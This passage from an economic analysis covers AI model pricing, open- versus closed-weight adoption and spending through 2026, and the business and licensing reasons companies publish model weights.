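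| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 August | $3 / $15, planned for September | $2 / $10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 August | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20, as a promotion |

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the July price cuts to efficiency. It reports that Sol rewrote some of the software that runs the model, which lowered serving costs by 20%, and that Sol's experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient. Together, those gains would reduce costs by about 30%, which is more than enough to cover Terra's 20% price cut but far less than Luna's 80%. The rest of Luna's cut must have come from savings that OpenAI did not quantify or from its profit margin.

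Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that the cuts came three weeks after launch, when such cuts often take months, and that cheaper Chinese open models had put OpenAI and Anthropic under pressure. Liu's *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (2026) cites price gaps such as $4.40 per million output tokens for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 against $10 for Sonnet 5. The size of the cuts fits pressure from open models, since the deepest was on OpenAI's cheapest model, where open models offer the most alternatives. But closed rivals also compete hardest there, and neither article tries to separate the effects of open and closed competition.

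Anthropic introduced Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10 and planned to raise the price to $3 and $15 in September, but on 10 August it made the lower price permanent. According to The Stack, it gave no reason. Willison noted that Sonnet 5 divides the same text into about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6, which cost $3 and $15. Sending the same document would therefore have cost about 30% more than with Sonnet 4.6 at the planned rates, and costs about 13% less at the rates Anthropic kept.

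### Why did DeepSeek raise its prices?

DeepSeek raised its prices on 16 August, while its American competitors were cutting theirs. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reports that V4-Pro output went from 87 cents per million tokens to $3.96 at peak hours and half that at other times. The smaller V4-Flash went from 28 cents to $1.32 at peak. The price of cached input rose most. Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) gives V4-Pro's peak rate for cached input as 0.3 yuan, 12 times the old rate of 0.025, a serious increase for anyone running agents.

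The old prices had not lasted long. V4-Pro's output cost $3.48 until DeepSeek cut the price by three-quarters that spring, according to Devtake. Peak pricing applies for seven hours a day, so a customer who used the model evenly around the clock would now pay about $2.56 on average, still less than the original $3.48.

DeepSeek said it was raising its API prices "to allocate resources more reasonably", and Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* reported that demand for computing was outpacing supply. Before DeepSeek published the details, an analyst at the Korean firm KB Securities expected it to at most double its prices, because other hosts could run the same weights and charge less (Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Announces API Price Hike*). DeepSeek more than doubled the off-peak price and raised the peak price more than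 fourfold.

The weights of the new V4-Pro were public, but other hosts did not quickly undercut DeepSeek's prices. Doubleword's price page for *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists $3.96 for immediate output, the same as DeepSeek's peak rate, and half that for customers who wait up to a day. The reseller APIYI (2026) told customers that when DeepSeek ran short of capacity, APIYI had to use BytePlus and Alibaba Cloud, which charged it more.

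This is evidence against a steady fall in prices, but language models could still be a commodity. Electricity is a commodity, and its price rises in the evening when power stations are busy. Free weights don't relieve a shortage of chips. When every chip is in use, serving one more customer means turning another away, so the marginal cost of a token is higher than the cost of the electricity used to generate it.

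### Kimi K3 and prices in late 2026

Hosts did not compete much on price when Kimi K3 came out. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven hosts offering it on OpenRouter on 27 July, just after Moonshot published the weights. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so a host needs a lot of expensive hardware to offer the model, and the licence may discourage large hosts from undercutting Moonshot. Demand also exceeded what Moonshot could serve, so other hosts had little reason to charge less. These prices are from the day of release, and competition may have lowered them later.

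By autumn, some closed models cost less than well-known open ones. These are list prices per million tokens, with the month in which each took effect:

| Model | Weights | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Closed | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | Closed | $8 | $40 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Open | $3 | $15 |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | Closed | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (June) | Closed | $2 | $10 |
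| DeepSeek V4-Pro at peak (August) | Open | $1.32 | $3.96 |
| GPT-6 Luna (September) | Closed | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The most capable closed models still cost several times as much as Kimi K3, although Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is 20% cheaper than Fable 5.1 was. Among cheaper models, OpenAI now undercuts the open developers. GPT-6 Sol costs a third less than Kimi K3, and Luna's output costs less than DeepSeek V4-Flash's off-peak rate of 66 cents. These models differ in ability, so the table does not contradict the 90% discount that Demirer and colleagues measured between models with equal scores. But that measurement dates from December 2025, before OpenAI cut the price of its smallest model tenfold and DeepSeek raised its prices.

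## Do buyers treat models as interchangeable?

In 2025 most buyers did not treat models as interchangeable. Open models cost far less than closed models with similar test scores, yet customers of OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to hundreds of models through one account, sent about 80% of their tokens to closed models. By August 2026 open models were processing most of the tokens on OpenRouter and on a similar service run by Vercel, but closed models still accounted for 86% of the spending on Vercel's service.

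### The cheaper models that buyers passed over

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models sold far better than open ones despite costing about six times as much per token. They collected daily OpenRouter figures on use and prices between May and September 2025. Closed models averaged about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue, even though the open models in use scored 90% as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. In the week of 14 September, the leading developers' closed models took in $4.2 million, including $2.7 million for Anthropic's, while their open models took in $142,000.

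Nagle and Yue then estimated how much less use an open model got than a closed one with the same price and test scores. They fitted an equation of the form

log(tokens) = a × log(price) + b × scores + c × open,

where "open" separates the two kinds of model. Their estimates of c ran from −1.0 to −2.1. Because the equation is in logarithms, a value of −1.0 means that an open model got e^−1.0, or 37%, of the use of a comparable closed one, and −2.1 means that it got 12%. The result lost statistical significance when they let test scores matter differently for open and closed models. It is also only a correlation, as they say themselves.

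Nagle and Yue's best-known figure comes from choices they call dominated, in which users chose a closed model although an open one cost less and scored higher on a benchmark. They looked for such an alternative to each closed model in each week from June to August, and calculated what the closed model's users would have saved by switching. For example, Alibaba's open Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by 75% to 67% on GPQA and by 52% to 46% on a programming test. Qwen cost $0.18 per million input tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

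They repeated this with four benchmarks and three ways of choosing among several suitable open models. Switching would have cut total spending on OpenRouter by 57% to 80%, with a median of 70.6%, and raised average test scores by 14%. To extend the result to the whole market, they multiplied the median by an estimate of everything that customers spent on inference in 2025:

70.6% × $35.1 billion = $24.8 billion.

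### How solid is the $24.8 billion?

Market size is the least certain number in the calculation. Nagle and Yue started from a survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, which they read as showing $8.6 billion of spending in the first half of 2025. They assumed exponential growth for the rest of the year. Demirer and colleagues cite the same survey for a rise in spending from $3.5 billion at the start of the year to $8.4 billion by the middle. If those are yearly rates, as the wording suggests, steady growth would give a total of about $9.5 billion for 2025, and the forgone savings would be closer to $7 billion.

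Menlo's later figures also make the $35.1 billion estimate look high. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts enterprise spending on AI at $177 billion, more than four times the entire market a year earlier. The 2025 market would then have been less than about $44 billion, and $35.1 billion for inference alone would have been at least about four-fifths of it. Nagle and Yue's two other methods, based on Google's token counts and OpenAI's revenue, gave even higher estimates of $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion.

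The percentage saving has a different weakness. Anthropic took 62% of the money in the September week above. If its share was similar over the summer, customers could have saved 70% only if open models could do most of the work they gave to Claude. Demirer and colleagues report that nearly half of recent OpenRouter use was programming. But Nagle and Yue's programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench, consists of short competition problems. They note that SWE-bench tests changes to real software projects, which is closer to what people were paying Claude to do. GPQA's questions are also public, and open models look closer to closed ones on public tests than on private ones.

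Nagle and Yue also assumed that the replacement would use the same number of tokens as the closed model. But DeepSeek's R1, one of the models that most often dominated closed ones, produces long reasoning, and the extra tokens would have reduced the saving.

The estimate also did not subtract the cost of switching. Nagle told Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, that companies build "a whole ecosystem" around a closed model and that leaving it can be expensive at first. Benchmarks also don't measure things a business may reasonably pay for, such as reliable service, technical support and a supplier it can hold liable when something goes wrong.

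OpenRouter carried less than 1% of the market by most of Nagle and Yue's estimates. They argue that its customers are unusually willing to try open models, so the rest of the market probably passed up even more savings. That may be true of companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But the data also exclude companies that run open models on their own computers or buy access to them directly from a hosting company, and nobody knows how large those groups were.

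Some of the savings did not depend on open weights. Nagle and Yue calculated that if only closed models had existed, users of open models would have paid just $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion more across the market. The extra cost was this low because few people used open models and because small closed models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite series, were often a cheap substitute. A company using an old, expensive closed model could therefore have saved money by moving to a newer closed one.

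The study is good evidence that buyers did not choose by price and benchmark score alone. Its dollar figure is much less reliable and is an upper limit on waste, since some buyers had good reasons for their choice.

### Switching models but not suppliers

Demirer and colleagues studied the same marketplace throughout 2025. They write in their introduction that open models' share of tokens stayed below 30%, but their detailed figures show it rising from 25% in January to 45% in August and falling back to 25% by December. They attribute the fall to popular closed models from xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap programming model. Nagle and Yue's estimate for the same marketplace that summer differs, at between 15% and 30%.

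Both studies found that price mattered less than it would for a commodity. On OpenRouter, a host's sales rose by only about 1.1% for each 1% cut in its price (the price elasticity of demand). A host that cut its price by 10% would therefore sell about 12% more tokens but take in about 1% more money.

This figure compares hosts that sell the same open model, so it doesn't measure how many Claude users would switch to DeepSeek if the price difference grew. whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible* nevertheless treats it as a fact about competition in the whole market. Closed models' prices rarely changed in 2025, so researchers had little data on how users respond to those changes.

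New releases show more clearly which models compete with each other. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Customers changed models quickly, but they replaced Anthropic's older model with its newer one rather than with a rival's.

This helps explain how turnover could be high while prices stayed far apart. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed in February, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that by November 2026 models on Vercel's service had a half-life of about six weeks. Fast turnover shows that changing models is easy, but not that buyers consider them equal, since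 people also switch quickly when one model is clearly better.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at company accounts on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In mid-2025, slightly more than half of the firms used only one model in a given month, down from over 75% two years earlier. Most of the others used a single model for more than 90% of their work, which suggests they were trying out the other models. Azure's customers mainly used OpenAI's models at the time, so these figures are little evidence of how firms choose between open and closed models.

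Larger applications also tend to use more models. On Vercel's service in May 2026, the smallest applications mostly ran on one model, while most of those with over a million requests used 11 or more, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). A company with a large bill has more reason to find out which jobs a cheaper model can do.

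### The shift to open models in 2026

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, publishes monthly figures for the models its customers use. The figures here come from its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. The August figures come from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
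|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

Usage on OpenRouter also shifted toward open models. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* put their share of its tokens at 69% in mid-2026, and Mozilla found that eight of OpenRouter's ten most used models in August had open weights. In early December, the top ten in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* included only two models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked first with 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, about eight times as many as Claude Opus 5.5.

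Large companies, by contrast, described limited use of open models. Scott Likens, an AI engineer at the consulting firm PwC, said in August that open models were among the top three subjects clients raised, but added, "I don't see it at scale at this point". For *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) spoke to several executives who were still running trials. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense-management company Ramp, called the growth in business spending on open models "marginal but meaningful". In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, but those models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

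Both accounts can be true because one measures tokens and the other measures firms. Suppose that 95 companies each use a million tokens a day from closed models, and five start-ups each run agents that use 100 million a day from open ones. Open models then process 84% of the tokens, although only 5% of the companies use them. OpenRouter and Vercel mostly serve software developers, who adopt new models early, whereas large firms are more likely to have contracts with closed-model laboratories or cloud companies.

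The marketplaces also miss much open-model use. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise" and reports that one host, Fireworks, serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day from models its customers have customised. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens from all models in the week to 22 November, an average of 30 trillion a day, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight* (2026). OpenRouter's rankings may therefore understate how much open models matter to companies that adapt them for their own work.

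### Why most of the tokens bring in little of the money

If open models process a share s of the tokens, and a closed token costs k times as much as an open one, then

open models' share of spending = s / (s + k × (1 − s)).

Open models handled 56% of the tokens on Vercel's service in August but received 14% of the spending, so customers spent about 8 times as much per token on closed models (k ≈ 8). At that ratio, open models would need 89% of the tokens to collect half of the money. An open model can therefore be very popular and still take little revenue from closed ones, particularly if people use it for work they would not have paid closed-model prices for.

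The same split appears within OpenAI, a closed laboratory. Kitson reports that its two expensive models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, processed 27% of OpenAI's tokens on Vercel's service in early September and brought in 71% of its revenue there. The cheap Luna and Nano models processed more than twice as many tokens but brought in about a ninth as much revenue. Much of the difference between token share and revenue share therefore comes from the difference between cheap and expensive work, regardless of who owns the weights.

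Buyers differ widely in how much ability they need. In late 2025, the models OpenRouter customers chose averaged 0.51 on the rescaled Artificial Analysis index for programming and 0.32 for translation. About 90% of tokens came from models scoring roughly 0.6 or lower, when the best available scored over 0.7. Most work did not need the best model, and a growing share of that work has since gone to open models. Vercel found that DeepSeek's gains in July were concentrated in consumer products such as personal assistants.

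Customers with harder work kept paying for Anthropic's models. Anthropic received at least 61% of the spending on Vercel's service in every month from December 2025 to August 2026, when its share was 64%. Its customers still looked for savings. Nine out of ten teams that had been using Claude Fable 5 cut back on it in August, but more of them moved to Anthropic's Opus 5, at roughly half the price, than to any other model. Claude users had behaved similarly after the release of 3.7 Sonnet.

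Some competition exists at the top, mainly among closed laboratories. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out two days apart in September at the same price, and Astra accounted for 7.7% of Vercel's total spending in its first 12 days, compared with 3.7% for Fable 5.1. On 30 November, Google's models drew more spending on OpenRouter than Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). DeepSeek led OpenRouter by tokens at the time.

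### Closed laboratories' revenue

Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast as open models spread in 2026, though growth had slowed by October, according to Patience (2026) in *Edition 15*. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* that the company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. Dina (2026) adds in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* that the company made a profit on an adjusted basis, which leaves out some costs.

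By 31 October 2026, Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That was $10 billion more than a month earlier, and 11,900 customers were paying over $100,000 a year (TMTPost, *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元*, 2026). The same filing warns that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, 2026).

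OpenAI did less well. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026), though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. OpenAI's total is not directly comparable with Anthropic's, which counts sales through partners in full. It is unclear whether OpenAI lost business to open models, to Anthropic or to neither.

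The commodity argument is about how far prices exceed marginal cost, so high revenue alone does not refute it. Oil companies sell a commodity and have enormous revenue. Anthropic's adjusted profit suggests that it charges well above what it costs to produce a token, because it also has to pay for research and training. But customers are buying more than a model. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on their own benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for daily work. They said this was because Anthropic's software, such as the programming tool Claude Code, was better, and because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work.

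Revenue figures also cannot show what closed laboratories would have charged without open rivals. Patience argues that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price". If so, Anthropic's sales could keep growing while open models limit what it earns per sale.

### Habit or quality?

Nagle and Yue list about ten possible reasons why buyers stayed with closed models, but cannot tell from their data which ones matter. Some are mistakes or habits. For example, companies told them that using an open model would expose private data to competitors, which is untrue if the company runs the model itself. Managers may also choose a famous supplier because nobody will blame them for it. Nagle and Yue compare this with the early years of open source software, which large companies distrusted and later adopted. If the same happens with open models, closed laboratories' share of spending will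 fall as buyers learn.

Others think buyers are paying for real qualities that benchmarks miss. Demirer and colleagues found that test scores alone explained only 10% of the variation in models' prices. Openness, age and a few technical features brought this to 46%, and adding the developer's identity raised it to 59%. Whoisnnamdi takes this as a sign of how much trust and reputation are worth. But some developers' models could also perform better on long, messy tasks, so the figures do not show whether buyers are paying for a brand or a better model.

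If habit were the main reason buyers stay with closed models, those who already have access to every model and watch their bills closely should be the first to leave, for hard work as well as easy work. Vercel's customers roughly fit that description. Between April and August 2026 they moved a huge volume of tokens to open models, so their habits cannot have been strong. Yet they kept giving Anthropic more than 60% of their spending, even though DeepSeek and Kimi were available through the same service. That is hard to explain by ignorance or inertia, and suggests they thought Claude was worth the price for demanding work.

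That evidence comes from software developers, and habit may well be stronger in large firms, where changing suppliers involves lawyers, security reviews and staff training. Smartsheet, which makes work-management software, told Kulp that it mostly used Anthropic's and Amazon's models but might later send simple tasks to open ones. SmartBear, another software company, spent a year and a half learning what AI could do for it before asking whether a cheaper model could do the same job. If many firms are doing the same, open models' share of business spending should keep rising even if the gap in quality stays the same.

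## Why do companies give weights away?

Most large companies that publish weights earn their money from other businesses, such as advertising, chips or cloud computing, and can gain when models become cheap. Developers whose main product is a model face a harder choice, because every host that runs their weights competes with their own service. Since 2025, companies of both kinds have held back their best models or restricted who can sell the output.

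### Making the other product cheap

In his 2002 essay "Strategy Letter V", the programmer Joel Spolsky tried to explain why companies such as IBM paid people to write software and then gave it away. He argued that a clever company tries to turn its complements, the products people use alongside its own, into commodities. IBM was becoming a consulting business, and clients who paid nothing for software had more to spend on consultants.

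Suppose a shop will pay up to $100 a month for an AI assistant that answers its customers' questions. If the model behind the assistant costs $60, the company that supplies everything else can charge at most $40. If the model's price falls to $10, that company can charge up to $90. The extra $50 may justify training a model and giving it away. But rivals get the same free model, so the company keeps the gain only if they cannot easily copy the rest of its product.

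Spolsky's example of a company that got this wrong was Sun Microsystems, which sold computers. Sun gave away software, which made sense, but it also promoted Java, a programming language that let the same program run on anyone's computer. That made Sun's hardware easier to replace.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, applied similar reasoning to AI in his July 2024 letter "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Meta sells advertising in its apps, and Zuckerberg argued that publishing its Llama models "doesn't undercut" its revenue because selling access to models was not its business. He also expected so much competition that Meta would not lose a lasting lead by giving away any one model.

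Zuckerberg's letter also argued that releasing open models would help Meta avoid relying on a competitor's closed model. Meta's apps run on Apple's phones, where Apple decides what they may do, and Zuckerberg called this a "major reason" for favouring open models, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*. He also cited Meta's experience of publishing its server designs. Other companies adopted the designs, suppliers geared their factories to them, and Meta saved billions of dollars on its own equipment.

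### Chips and cloud computing

Nvidia gains from free models because people need chips to run them. It also benefits from having many customers. If a few closed laboratories did all the work, they could bargain harder, and some, such as Google, design their own chips. Nvidia publishes a family of open models called Nemotron. In July 2026 it hosted an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026), in which model developers, cloud companies and open source groups argued for open weights.

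Nvidia gains only if people run the models on its chips, but a free model helps every chip maker whose products can run it. Moonshot tested Kimi K3 on Nvidia's H200 and on other makers' chips, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models and charges companies to run them on its cloud. By August 2026, people had published more than 150,000 derivatives of Qwen models. These all need computing power, but their owners can buy it from Amazon as easily as from Alibaba. This may be one reason Alibaba keeps some models, such as Qwen3-Max, closed.

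### Developers that mainly sell models

Moonshot and DeepSeek have no advertising, chip or cloud business to support their releases. Moonshot said it published K3 to spread advanced AI faster and to promote research. Those reasons do not explain how it expects to pay for the next model.

Reputation and recruitment are stronger reasons to give weights away. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a model closed protects a company only briefly. He said that DeepSeek lost little by publishing, and that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, which helps the company recruit them. A free model can also make a small company famous much faster than advertising a paid one would.

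When a company releases a model's weights, outsiders improve the product for free, as Gerganov and others did for LLaMA. Once programmers have tools and habits that suit one family of models, they can adopt the next model in that family more easily than one from another family.

Open weights also let Chinese developers reach customers who would never use the developers' own services. An American bank that refuses to send documents to a server in China can run the weights on its own computers or pay an American host. However, a developer such as Moonshot earns nothing from such a customer unless the model's licence requires payment.

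### Meta's change of course

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it let most companies use the model commercially, and at first this brought the outside help that Zuckerberg wanted. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted the derivative models published on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The share based on Meta's models peaked at 44% in August 2024, soon after Llama 3.1 came out.

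Developers then moved to Qwen, whose share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell to 11%. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment, and Meta had promoted it with a leaderboard score from an experimental version that it did not publish. On OpenRouter, Meta's models accounted for 37% of the tokens processed by the leading open models in January 2025, but a year later Meta had no model among the ten most used. Llama kept its 11% share of derivatives with few recent releases, which suggests that habit gave Meta limited protection.

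In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", citing the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, 2025). By then Meta had set up a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang. Its first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 without downloadable weights. People could use it only through Meta's apps and, later, by paying for access.

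Meta cited safety as its reason for being more cautious about releasing weights, but its business had also changed. Fewer outsiders were improving its models, so Meta gained less from publishing them. It was also starting to sell access to Muse Spark, which weakened Zuckerberg's argument that giving weights away would not reduce its revenue.

Meta's closed period lasted four months. On 10 August it published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that runs on a good home computer, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. The September edition of Mozilla's report mentions a major US laboratory that had returned to open weights in the previous six weeks, almost certainly Meta.

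Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model only five days earlier. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) takes this as a sign that Meta was responding to an event. Kimi K3's weights had come out two weeks before, and politicians in Washington had been debating a ban on open models. But a company cannot train a model like Glimmer in five days, and Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) notes that Axios had reported in April that Meta planned new open releases. The events of July may have affected the timing or the promise about Muse Spark 1.2, but Meta had probably already planned some kind of return to open releases.

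*The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Zuckerberg published with Meta's Glimmer, makes a political argument in place of the commercial one of 2024. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He concludes that wide access to AI is safer than leaving it to a few institutions.

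The essay also calls for Washington to ease restrictions on training data and protect distillation. Meta would benefit from both, and it trained Glimmer on Muse Spark's output. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta hopes openness will win support from users and the government and help it regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

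### Keeping the best model closed

On 15 October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open, after further safety training. The model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion for each token. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that by Meta's own figures, the model was well ahead of other American open models on a test of agents but behind Kimi K3 at coding, scoring 76.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to Kimi K3's 85.

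By then Meta had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang gave security and performance as reasons why Meta generally does not publish its most advanced technology. But in 2024 Meta had published its best model at the time, the largest Llama 3.1.

OpenAI had done something similar in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first language models with public weights since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger model has about 120 billion weights and roughly matched o4-mini, a small closed model that OpenAI was already selling. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it kept closed.

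OpenAI sells access to models, so gpt-oss could have taken customers from its own service. But DeepSeek and Alibaba were already giving away capable models, and some customers, such as hospitals that must keep records on their own computers, could not use OpenAI's service. Much of the revenue that gpt-oss put at risk was therefore already at risk, and OpenAI gained users who might later pay for something better. Lambert and Brand found that downloads of the larger gpt-oss model were far above the norm for its size, and that the gpt-oss models had overtaken those of Mistral, which had been publishing weights for years.

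### A mathematical model of when openness pays

Xu and colleagues study how open a developer should be if it sells access to its own model. Their analysis has three companies. The incumbent sells a model. The deployer adapts that model into an application and earns θ for each unit of use. The entrant arrives in a second period with a cheap rival model of equal ability.

In the first period the incumbent chooses a high or low fee per unit of use, w, and a level of openness, η, between zero and some maximum. Openness includes anything that makes the model easier to adapt, such as weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. To attract Q units of use, the deployer has to spend

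c × Q² / (1 + η)

on adapting the model, where c is a constant. Its most profitable choice is

Q = (1 + η) × (θ − w) / 2c,

so greater openness and a lower fee both lead to more use.

In the second period the deployer can switch to the entrant. Experience with the incumbent's model makes it cheaper to keep adapting that model, and divides the cost by 1 + kQ. Here k measures how much the deployer learns from each unit of use that would not help it with a different model. But anything the incumbent published also makes the entrant's model easier to adapt, and divides that cost by 1 + η. If the two developers then offer the same terms, the deployer stays with the incumbent only if

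kQ ≥ η.

The incumbent can therefore charge a high fee, be fully open and accept that the deployer will leave, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest. It can keep the high fee and publish less, so that the deployer stays (Defend). Or it can charge a low fee, so that the deployer uses the model heavily and learns enough to stay even though much of the work is public (Dominate). The best choice depends on k. In one of their examples, θ is 5, c is 1, the fee is 2.5 or 0.5 and the maximum openness is 1.5. Their formulas then give these results:

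| k | Best strategy | Fee | Openness | First-period use | Incumbent's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.1 | 9.0 |

As k rises, the best level of openness first falls sharply and then rises again. If k is 0.25, a rule requiring full openness would prevent the incumbent from keeping the deployer. The incumbent would then raise its fee to 2.5, and first-period use would fall from 5.1 to 3.1. Second-period use would rise from 12.9 to 14.1 because the entrant's model would be easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap if the early loss outweighs the later gain.

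Nobody has measured k for real applications. Xu and colleagues suggest giving teams different amounts of practice with one model and comparing what it costs them to adapt it to new tasks. Their analysis also leaves out income from advertising or chips, so it does not describe Meta in 2024 or Nvidia.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that the incumbent always controls the price of running its model. Once the weights are public, another host can charge less, and Harvest fails because it depends on charging a high fee for a fully open model. A developer can regain some control over the price through its licence.

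### Licences as business tools

| Licence | Can a company run the model and sell the output? | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (February 2023) | No | Research only |
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Yes, unless it has over 700 million monthly users | No use of output to improve rival models |
| MIT or Apache 2.0 (DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss, Muse Glimmer) | Yes | Keep the copyright and licence notices |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Yes | Large products must display the name "Kimi K2" |
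| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Above $20 million in yearly revenue, only with Moonshot's agreement | Affiliated companies' revenue counts |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Above $20 million in yearly revenue, only with Meta's agreement | Display a label; no military or critical infrastructure use |

Llama 2's limit affected only a few very large companies, such as Google and Apple, which had to ask Meta for a separate licence. Meta counted users at the time of release, so a start-up that later passed 700 million would keep its rights. Meta thus denied its biggest rivals a free model while letting almost everyone else use it, which fits the logic of complements. From Llama 3.1 on, Meta also lifted its restriction on training other models on Llama's output, but required the new model's name to start with "Llama", which advertised Meta's models.

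Meta released Glimmer under the much looser Apache licence, without the limit on users or the list of banned uses. Patience argues that this cost Meta almost no revenue, because it would have sold little access to a model of that size against free competitors. For Muse Spark Open, which companies might well pay to use, Meta wrote a new licence with what it calls "limited commercial terms". Developers who adapt the model or build it into their own software pay nothing, but large hosts need a separate agreement.

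Moonshot had used the same threshold three months earlier. According to the clauses Willison quotes, Kimi K2's licence required only a credit, from companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. K3's requires an agreement from any host that, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million over 12 months. The new revenue threshold is a twelfth of the old one and counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue from other products. Moonshot had a clear reason to ask for more. In July 2026 Mozilla reported that open models handled about a third of AI use but received only 4% of the revenue.

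### Can any host still run the model?

Under the new licences, the premise that any host can sell the output holds only for small hosts, and successful hosts grow quickly. Fireworks, which handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, would pass $20 million in revenue in five days even if it charged 10 cents per million tokens.

If an agreement includes a fee for each token, the host has to add that to its own costs:

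lowest sustainable price = computing cost + fee to the developer.

Competition can still reduce the host's profit, but it cannot push the price below this level. The developer would then collect a premium on an open model, much as closed developers do.

Early prices are consistent with this. On 16 October, a day after Muse Spark Open's release, ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five hosts, all charging $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Most of K3's first hosts also matched Moonshot's price, whereas Demirer and colleagues found a wide spread in 2025. The agreements could explain the identical prices, but hosts may also have copied one another at launch and started to compete later.

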